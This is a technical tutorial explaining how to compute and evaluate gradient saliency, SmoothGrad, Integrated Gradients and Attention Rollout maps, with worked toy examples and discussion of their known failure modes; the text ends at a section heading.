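# Gradient Saliency, SmoothGrad and Attention Rollout: How to Compute and Judge Maps of Input Relevance

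## What a relevance map is and which question each method answers

A relevance map gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a number meant to show how much that part mattered to the model's output. The parts can be the pixels of a photograph, square patches of it, or the words of a sentence, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap laid over the input. Researchers also call these maps saliency maps, sensitivity maps or attribution maps, without much consistency. Gradient saliency makes the map from the plain gradient of the output score. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over noisy copies of the input. Attention Rollout instead multiplies together the attention matrices inside a transformer.

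Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that shows why the choice matters. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, and someone asks which pixels led to the label. One reasonable answer is the red comb and wattle, which mark the bird as a rooster. Another is the flowers. Changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would most probably raise the rooster score, so the score is sensitive to them even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions, and anyone reading a heatmap with a bright patch on the flowers has to know which question the map answers.

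In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) imagine ten AI doctors who diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy. They suggest that most patients would first want someone to show them the cancer in the scan.

### The model as a function with a slope

An image classifier is a function that takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A language model returns one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

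Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for rooster, hen and duck become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the hen logit drops to 0, the rooster probability rises to 0.94 even though the rooster logit hasn't changed. A map of the rooster probability can therefore highlight pixels that affect only the hen logit, so many maps explain the logit instead.

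The gradient of a logit contains one slope for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the logit rises as that value increases and all the others stay fixed. In a toy model with the score *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, the slopes are 3 and 0.5 whatever the values of *x*₁ and *x*₂. A deep network is not linear, so its slopes differ from one photograph to the next and describe the score well only for inputs close to the given photograph. They are quick to compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, yields all of them in one backward pass.

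Much of the nonlinearity in these networks comes from the ReLU, which returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. As long as the same units stay on, a network built from linear steps and ReLUs is a straight-line function of its input. When a unit switches on or off, the network's gradient jumps, so two photographs that look identical to a person can have quite different gradients.

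### What goes on inside a transformer

Gradients can be computed for any differentiable network, but Attention Rollout needs a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the architecture to images with the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. The model adds a CLS token in front of these, which corresponds to no patch and collects the information the classifier will need.

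Tokens exchange information in the attention step. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It takes the dot product of token *i*'s query with every token's key, scales the results, and applies softmax to them. This produces row *i* of the attention matrix, a row of positive weights that sum to one. Token *i* then receives the average of all the value vectors, weighted by this row.

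Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own attention matrix, and a learned linear projection combines the heads' outputs. The smallest ViT model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one photograph produces 144 attention matrices, each 197 × 197. These must be condensed in some way to produce a single map.

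Attention is only part of a layer. A residual connection adds each token's old vector to the output of the attention step, so the token keeps much of the information it already had. An MLP, a small network with its own residual connection, then processes each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU in the MLP, while ViT uses GELU, a smoother function. According to *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025), modern variants use SwiGLU and normalise the vectors before each step instead of after it.

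The ViT classifier computes its logits from the CLS token's final vector alone, so a patch can influence the label only if information from it has reached that vector. Some vision transformers average the patch vectors instead, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues found worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate. Text generators typically have no CLS token. They predict the next token from the vector at the last position, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

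### Sensitivity, contribution and routing

People who ask what mattered to a model may have any of these in mind:

- Sensitivity: what happens to the score if this value changes slightly?
- Contribution: how much of the score comes from this value?
- Routing: how much of this token did the model mix into the final representation?

The toy model shows how sensitivity and contribution differ. If *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 10, the score is 5. The score is six times as sensitive to *x*₁ as to *x*₂, but the whole 5 comes from *x*₂ because *x*₁ is 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that the natural measure of contribution in a linear model like this one is the weight times the value.

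Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution using a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?", and contribution concerns "what makes this image a car?" The squared slopes add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the score is at that image, whereas contributions should add up to the score itself. The function can be nearly flat at a very confident prediction, so the slopes can be small even when the score is high.

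Routing is a separate question, because a model can take in a word that counts against its answer. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", but "cabinets" favors a plural. In a similar sentence about an article on large systems, the model correctly chose the singular, and Attention Rollout gave fairly high weight to both "article" and "systems". These weights may well describe routing accurately, since information from both words can reach the CLS token's vector, but they would be misleading as a list of the words that supported the singular.

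Relevance maps do not show cause and effect in the world outside the model. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the causal reading of such maps a pervasive failure. They also argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states the assumptions behind each.

### Where the methods came from

The gradient map predates the deep-learning boom. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability at a particular case to explain why a classifier gave that case its label. Most existing methods only ranked features for a dataset as a whole.

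In their most convincing test, they trained a model to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using 2,000 of 6,512 compounds for training and the rest for testing. Of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful, nine had mostly positive slopes. One of the nine was the epoxide group, but its slopes were just below zero in steroids, which agrees with an established finding that steroids are immune to its effect. A single ranking for the whole dataset would not have shown this exception.

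*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using the logit as the score. The paper correctly described the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and added that these pixels can be expected to lie on the object. This second claim moves from sensitivity to something closer to contribution, and it can fail, as the rooster behind the flowers shows. Still, it often held well enough to be useful. With some colour segmentation added, the maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%, but it was trained for localisation and their network was not.

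This vanilla gradient measures sensitivity at one specific input. Multiplying it by the input, value by value, gives gradient × input, which is meant to measure contribution and does so exactly in a linear model such as the toy one.

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues at Google introduced SmoothGrad. They had noticed that gradient maps of photographs are full of speckle, and suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply under changes to the input that are too small to be meaningful. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but averages it over a neighbourhood of the input.

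Attention Rollout estimates how information from each input token is routed through a model's attention layers. Abnar and Zuidema developed it for text in 2020 because information from different tokens becomes so mixed in the higher layers that the attention weights there no longer correspond to individual words. Later that year, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it to make the image maps in their ViT paper.

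### A map can look right and be wrong

A method may not answer its question well. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers had often confused the two.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cars by the highway behind them, a shortcut that Mucsányi and colleagues use as an example. A faithful map would highlight the asphalt, which would look broken but could alert the developer to the fault. A map that highlighted the car body would satisfy almost anyone, but it would be wrong and could not reveal the fault.

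*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network and draws crisp outlines of objects. When the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, erasing everything it had learned, the maps stayed almost the same. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures. A sharp outline of a bird in such a map is therefore mostly a property of the photograph, though a viewer would naturally take it as evidence that the network had used the bird. Vanilla gradient maps did change when the weights changed.

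Visual inspection is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The objection also applies to scores that look objective. Sarpong and Commey point out that if a researcher measures how well a map overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object, the result partly reflects agreement with that person. The localisation result of Simonyan and colleagues is good evidence that gradients tend to be large on objects, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence about what the network relied on.

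Readers can also make the mistake of dismissing a noisy map as inaccurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle in a gradient map might accurately describe the network, which could really depend on scattered pixels that seem random to a person. A cleaner map is therefore easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

How much a map's faithfulness matters depends on who will act on the map. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They doubt that any method will prove faithful on every input, so they want researchers to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended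 use.

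## Computing a gradient map

A vanilla gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels or words the input has. For an image classifier, the procedure is:

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the logit of the predicted class. Any single number that depends on the outputs will do, such as another class's logit or the difference between two logits.
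2. Run the image forward through the trained network and keep the intermediate values. Switch off dropout and any other randomness meant only for training.
3. Run backpropagation from the chosen output to the input. The result is an array of slopes with the same shape as the image, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 150,528 slopes, three for each pixel.
4. Reduce the three slopes at each pixel to one number.
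5. Rescale these numbers and show them as a heatmap.

Training uses the same backward pass to compute gradients for the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, so you can switch off their gradients to save time. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for one example on a language model with the weight gradients off. The backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069. The main extra requirement is memory to hold the intermediate values. By comparison, covering each part of the input in turn and rerunning the model takes one forward pass per part.

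### What the slopes approximate

In a linear model, *S*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, the slopes are simply the weights *w*. Simonyan and colleagues approximated a deep network by such a model near the given image *x*⁰, using a first-order Taylor expansion:

*S*(*x*) ≈ *S*(*x*⁰) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ⁰), where *g*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*⁰

The numbers *g*ᵢ are the gradient map. For a linear model, the formula is exact at any distance from *x*⁰. For a ReLU network, it is exact until some unit switches on or off, after which it can be badly wrong.

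A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand:

*S* = 3·ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 2·ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2)

At the input (2, 1) the first unit receives 3 and the second receives 1. Both are on, and the score is 3·3 − 2·1 = 7. Since each unit has a slope of 1, the backward pass only has to multiply and add the weights:

∂*S*/∂*x*₁ = 3·2 − 2·1 = 4

∂*S*/∂*x*₂ = 3·(−1) − 2·1 = −5

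The gradient map is (4, −5). Raising *x*₁ from 2 to 2.1 gives a score of 7.4, which matches the slope of 4. Doing the same check on a few pixels is a good way to catch errors in code.

Gradient × input is (2·4, 1·(−5)) = (8, −5). These sum to 3, but the score is 7. The missing 4 comes from the bias, the constant −2 inside the second unit. If the bias counts as a third input with the value −2, its slope is also −2, because the output subtracts the second unit twice. Their product is 4, which brings the total to 7.

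Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the score of any ReLU network equals gradient × input summed over all inputs, plus gradient × bias summed over all biases. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and gradient × input alone adds up to the score. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict when they list the method as complete only for linear models. In networks with biases, the sum of gradient × input can fall far short of the score. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the running averages stored in batch normalisation layers also act as biases, and are often much larger than the explicit ones. Transformers contain softmax, GELU and normalisation steps whose outputs are not proportional to their inputs, so gradient × input does not generally add up to the logit.

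The products can also differ from the drop in score when an input is set to zero. Setting *x*₂ to 0 raises the score from 7 to 12, which matches its product of −5. Setting *x*₁ to 0 lowers the score by 7, but its product is 8. They differ because both units switch off as *x*₁ falls to 0, and the slope at (2, 1) contains no information about that.

At the input (0.4, 1) the units receive −0.2 and −0.6. Both are off, so the score and every gradient are zero, and the map is blank. If *x*₁ rises above 0.5, the first unit switches on and the score increases with a slope of 6. This is a simple example of saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient is near zero because small changes to it barely change the score.

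The gradient is also the same for all inputs that turn on the same units. The scores at (2, 1) and (3, 1) are 7 and 11, but the gradient is (4, −5) at both. Around these points the network computes 4*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ + 4, and the map, with only one number per input, leaves out the constant 4. Srinivas and Fleuret used this observation to prove that, in general, no map with one number per input can both stay constant across such a region and allow someone to recover the score.

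### The 2013 localisation experiment

Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps on a convolutional network they had trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions.

To turn a map into a box around the object, they took the map's brightest 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as examples of the background's. A segmentation algorithm then divided the picture by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the network's top five class predictions. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for their entry the year before, which had used a fully supervised method on the same dataset.

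Some of those errors had nothing to do with the maps, because the challenge required the right label as well as the right box, and the network's five guesses missed the correct class on 17.7% of validation images. But the maps did not find the objects' outlines by themselves. Simonyan and colleagues added the colour step because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

### Turning slopes into a picture

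Smilkov and colleagues found that the way gradients are converted to colours can greatly affect the impression a map gives. Most of the choices in this conversion depend on what the reader wants a bright pixel to mean.

A positive slope means that raising the pixel's value would raise the score, and a negative slope means that lowering it would. Taking absolute values discards this distinction. Smilkov and colleagues consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For ordinary photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values, possibly because a ball has negative slopes when it is dark on a bright background and positive slopes when it is white on a dark one. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes drawing the positive and negative slopes as two separate maps, which preserves the sign.

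Absolute values tend to score better in tests. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) modified five gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, and found that absolute values generally improved results. Keeping only the positive gradients also helped. But absolute values can make a map less specific to the class it is meant to explain. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) took absolute or positive values before summing over the channels of a hidden layer, and the resulting maps highlighted the prominent objects in a picture regardless of the class. Hidden layers have many more channels than the three colours of a pixel, so the finding applies to input gradients only by analogy. It is still a reason to store the signed gradients and take absolute values only for display.

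The three colour channels raise a similar choice. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute slope. The code for SmoothGrad sums the absolute slopes, according to *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019). *There and Back Again* (2020) considers a plain sum and the norm (the square root of the summed squares) as further options, and notes that its norm-based maps are less class-selective than others. Suppose pixel A has the slopes 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, and pixel B has 0.7, 0 and 0:

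| Reduction | Pixel A | Pixel B | Approximate meaning for small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute slope | 0.6 | 0.7 | Effect of changing only the most sensitive channel |
| Sum of absolute slopes | 1.2 | 0.7 | Effect of changing every channel equally, each in the direction that raises the score |
| Norm | 0.79 | 0.7 | Largest effect of any colour change of a fixed length |
| Signed sum | 0.2 | 0.7 | Effect of raising all three channels equally |

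Pixel A is brighter under two of these rules, and pixel B is brighter under the other two. None of the four is wrong, but anyone who publishes a map should state which rule they used.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and scaling the colours to those pixels turns almost everything else black. Smilkov and colleagues take absolute values and sum over channels, then cap the results at the 99th percentile to prevent this, and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. In a 224 by 224 picture, about 500 pixels have full brightness. Brightness is not comparable between maps because each image is scaled separately. A photograph with tiny gradients everywhere can produce as vivid a heatmap as one with large gradients, so it helps to print the uncapped maximum beside the map.

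Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the map measure each input value's contribution to the score rather than the score's sensitivity to that value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, give another reason to multiply. Apart from a scaling factor and some numerical details, the product matches a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. The multiplied maps also look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge between black and white in the image leaves an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

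Their other objection is that pixels with the value zero are always zero in the map. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. Many networks, including that of Simonyan and colleagues, receive images from which the average colour has been subtracted. Pixels of average colour then vanish from the map, and black ones can show up strongly. Anyone who uses gradient × input should check what zero represents in their data.

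### Gradients for words

A language model's input is a list of token numbers, which are discrete, so the output has no gradient with respect to them. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of values, and the backward pass stops at these embeddings. This gives one gradient vector per token, which has to be reduced to a single score.

The norm of this vector measures sensitivity. Liu and colleagues show that it is proportional to the largest change in the output that a small, fixed-length shift in the token's embedding could cause. The dot product of the gradient with the embedding, which is gradient × input summed over the token's values, measures contribution and has a sign. The two measures can disagree completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the norm gives the word "eastwood"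 the highest score of any token and the dot product gives it the lowest.

To test which reduction to trust, the researchers planted shortcuts in three text datasets. In the simplest shortcut, an invented token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. Models trained on this data classified nearly every planted example correctly, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the former must have relied on the planted tokens. The researchers then measured what share of the top-ranked tokens were planted.

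On BERT, an early transformer, the norm scored at least 0.99 in seven of nine settings and never below 0.87, while the dot product scored between 0.29 and 0.59. On an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the dot product found every single-token shortcut, but the norm scored around 0.5 in six of the nine settings. Averaging the gradient's values did badly on both models, probably because positive and negative values cancel. The plain gradient gave similar results whether it was computed from the logit or the probability. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much.

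The norm's advantage on BERT does not seem to extend to current text generators. Liu and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German. They zeroed the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct token fell. The norm and the dot product both did much better than choosing tokens at random, and each came out ahead in six of the twelve comparisons. The norm was slightly better on both LLaMA models and the dot product on both Qwen models, while on Gemma the better method depended on the task. Because the margins are so small, the choice can depend on whether the reader needs signed scores.

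### Which output to explain when a model writes at length

A gradient map for a single predicted token uses that token's logit, just as a map for an image class uses the logit of that class. When LLaMA-3.2 completed a description of a person, Liu and colleagues traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

Often the question is why the model preferred one answer to another, and a contrast between the two is then a better target. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-odds of HIGH against LOW, summing the probabilities of each answer's variant tokens. The softmax denominator cancels, so other words in the vocabulary do not affect the map. The paper multiplies gradients by activations at each token and layer, and uses a colour scale centred on zero to show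 which tokens favoured HIGH and which favoured LOW. The maps omit the chat formatting for readability, although the model still processed it.

In some tasks, such as translation, many phrasings are acceptable, so no single token is the right target. Liu and colleagues suggest two targets that don't require choosing a token. One is the length of the model's final vector, which controls how confident the prediction is. The other is based on the direction in which shifting that vector would most change the whole probability distribution. One of the two significantly outperformed the best conventional method in 10 of the 12 settings, even though the test measured the probability of one particular token.

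An answer of many tokens needs a further decision. Choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient, so the usual approach is to store the response and hold it fixed. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, take as their target the summed log-probability of the stored tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

*F* = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same target for spans of several tokens. HETA also computes second derivatives, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the span. A plain gradient of *F* takes one backward pass for a span of any length, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Alternatively, one can make a map for each generated token and then combine the maps. Huang and Chan (2026) take this approach in *Faithfulness Evaluation for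 Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, where they explain the next-token logit at each step and warn that noise can accumulate over the steps.

Summing maps leaves out the prompt's indirect influence when a model reasons in writing. Suppose a prompt mentions 5 apples and 7 more and asks for half the total, and the model writes "12" and then "6". The map for "6" may point mostly to the "12", which is not in the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, report that existing methods discard such links between generated tokens and add up only the direct effects of the prompt. Their method passes the credit given to "12" back to the tokens that led to it, until all of it rests on the prompt. This improved the faithfulness of several kinds of map by up to 40% on average. To keep the calculation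 stable, they drop negative scores, so their maps cannot show which words counted against the answer.

The sign matters again when token scores are grouped into sentences or steps. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) combines gradients with attention weights and takes absolute values so that positive and negative scores do not cancel within a reasoning step. The totals then measure how much influence a step had, but not its direction. Liang and colleagues keep the signs because they want the net effect of each passage.

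They also replace the gradient, which is the slope at one point, with an average slope. Their method runs the model twice, once on the original prompt and once with the words in question masked, and uses each operation's average slope between the two runs. In the two-unit network, the score rises from 0 to 7 between (0.4, 1) and (2, 1). The gradient at (2, 1) predicts a rise of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4. The average slopes of the two units over this interval are 3/3.2 and 1/1.6, which give *x*₁ an overall slope of 4.375 and a predicted rise of 4.375 × 1.6 = 7, which is exact. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, this method had the best score in one removal test on 10 of 13 tasks. The six rival methods did not include the plain gradient, so the size of the improvement over it is unknown.

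## Why a gradient map can mislead

A correctly computed gradient map is an exact list of slopes. It misleads when someone uses those slopes to answer a different question, such as what would happen if a feature were absent, or which features separate the predicted class from the others.

### Saturation

Once a feature has done all it can for a score, making it slightly stronger or weaker changes nothing, and its slope is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

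*S* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

Suppose a model's score is 0 at *x* = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until *x* = 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map is blank, even though removing *x* by setting it to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Gradient × input is also 0 at *x* = 2, because it multiplies the input by a gradient of 0.

As a measure of sensitivity, the zero is correct, but a reader will naturally take it to mean that the feature was unimportant.

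Large networks flatten out in a similar way. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) took 30 ImageNet photographs, scaled each one from black up to full brightness, and compared the activations inside the Inception image classifier at each step with those for the full photograph. In the deepest layer examined, the cosine distance between the two was below 0.01 for every image above 60% brightness. Activations in the later layers had almost stopped changing well before the photograph reached full brightness, so the gradient at full brightness contains little information about how the score built up.

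Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (average of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ along the line)

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score. The values always add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

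Integrated Gradients measures contribution relative to a baseline that someone has to choose. If the baseline is black, black pixels always get zero, as they do in gradient × input when black is coded as 0. There can also be more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. Suppose the score is the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, while a rival method from economics gives half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

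### Gradients that change between near-identical images

The two-unit network from the previous section, *S* = 3·ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 2·ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2), also shows how a tiny change to the input can reorder a map. At (1.01, 1) both units are on, the score is 3.04 and the gradient is (4, −5). At (0.99, 1) the second unit is off and the score is only slightly lower, at 2.94, but the gradient is (6, −3), so *x*₁ now has the steeper slope instead of *x*₂. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can jump like this wherever two linear pieces of the score meet, and there can be an enormous number of such places.

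Smilkov and colleagues looked for these jumps in a trained classifier. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a copy with very slight random noise, and plotted the slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values at each step. The first and last images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image on the path correctly, but the slopes changed a great deal. The plot shows each slope as a fraction of the largest in the gradient, so the changes were large relative to the rest of the map.

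Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, went beyond one pixel in one photograph and tested 512 ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8 levels, normally out of 255, and compared the map's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. On average, fewer than 30% were the same. Two random selections from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would share about 2%, so the map retained some information. The overlap for Integrated Gradients was no higher than 30% either. However, the random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so a reader can put more trust in which region of a map is bright than in which pixels are.

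Depth may be part of the cause. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained networks with random weights to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. Their simplest model took one number as input and had 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed its slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from each input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one input barely helped predict the slope at its neighbour.

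They also proved that, in a plain ReLU network with *L* layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. In the theorem, each unit is active for half of all inputs, and for a typical pair of inputs it is active for both a quarter of the time. A unit that is active for one input therefore has a one-half chance of being active for the other. With ten layers, about one in a thousand of the paths that are active for the first input are also active for the second.

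Residual connections slow this decay. For a 100-layer network with batch normalisation and residual connections, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1. The predicted correlation rises to 0.7 if the network divides each layer's output by ten before adding it back. In a plain network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures don't apply directly to relevance maps. They describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Two photographs that differ only by faint noise also share far more active units than a typical pair. The work gives a good reason to expect rough gradients in deep networks, but it doesn't measure how rough they are in a trained one.

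### Is the speckle true?

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses that researchers had proposed: saturation, the jumps between pieces, and the possibility that the speckle accurately describes the network. Smilkov and colleagues had acknowledged this last possibility.

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the maps in a similar way. They argue that when adding faint noise to an image transforms its map, the gradient has correctly captured the network's sensitivity at both the original and the noisy image, and the network itself is fragile.

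Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, offers some support for this view. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet has a noisy gradient map, while adversarially trained versions have sparse ones. The maps are made the same way, so the speckle must come from the network. The paper's explanation is that, for one choice of loss, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on total variation, which is roughly the sum of the absolute slopes. Such penalties tend to push most values to zero.

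A network's score can have a steep slope that barely affects its decisions. In the score *S* = *x* + 0.01·sin(1000*x*), for example, the sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope 1 + 10·cos(1000*x*), which swings between −9 and 11. Anyone who looked only at the slope would often get the sign of *x*'s overall effect wrong.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove a general version of this in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Any score is a mixture of slow and fast ripples, and taking the gradient amplifies each ripple in proportion to its frequency. Frequency here means how quickly the score rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the texture in the picture is. Fast ripples can therefore dominate the map even when they barely affect the score.

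The best way to reconcile the two views seems to be that the speckle accurately records the slopes but can be a poor guide to what decided the class. Nobody can yet tell from a particular map how much of its speckle is harmless ripple. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from the limits of the method.

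### A shift that softmax cancels

The gradient of a single logit can mislead even if the network is perfectly smooth, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by *e* to the power *g*(*x*), which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∇*g*. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradients of individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

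Suppose a model has two classes with the logits 3*x*₁ and *x*₂, and let *g* = 10*x*₂. The shifted logits are 3*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ and 11*x*₂. At the input (1, 1), the original logits are 3 and 1 and the shifted ones are 13 and 11, so both models give class 1 a probability of 0.88. Their gradients at this input are:

| What the map explains | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
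| Log-probability of class 1 | (0.36, −0.12) | (0.36, −0.12) |
| Logit of class 1 minus logit of class 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Raising *x*₂ makes class 1 less probable in both models, because *x*₂ is evidence for class 2. The original logit map assigns *x*₂ a value of zero. In the shifted model's map, *x*₂ has the largest value, and its sign is wrong.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a shift in a real image classifier, VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left position of the final pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They tested the effect on Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse map from the gradients at a late convolutional layer. The maps based on logits moved to the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps based on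 probabilities didn't change. The paper shows only a few example images, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged for any image.

More training would not remove the shift. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the shift is zero. In any ordinary classifier, the loss likewise does not determine the part its logits share, though the architecture and the initial weights will influence that part.

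This makes it puzzling that logit maps of ordinary networks so often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also works as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, and that the gradient reflects this. They trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, to make this implicit model of the images better or worse. Versions with a better implicit model had cleaner gradient maps, which were also better at identifying pixels that the classifier did not need. These maps were even better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels that the ordinary network did not need. A sensible-looking logit map may therefore partly show what images of the class look like, and show less about how the network distinguishes that class from the others.

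### Logit, probability or difference

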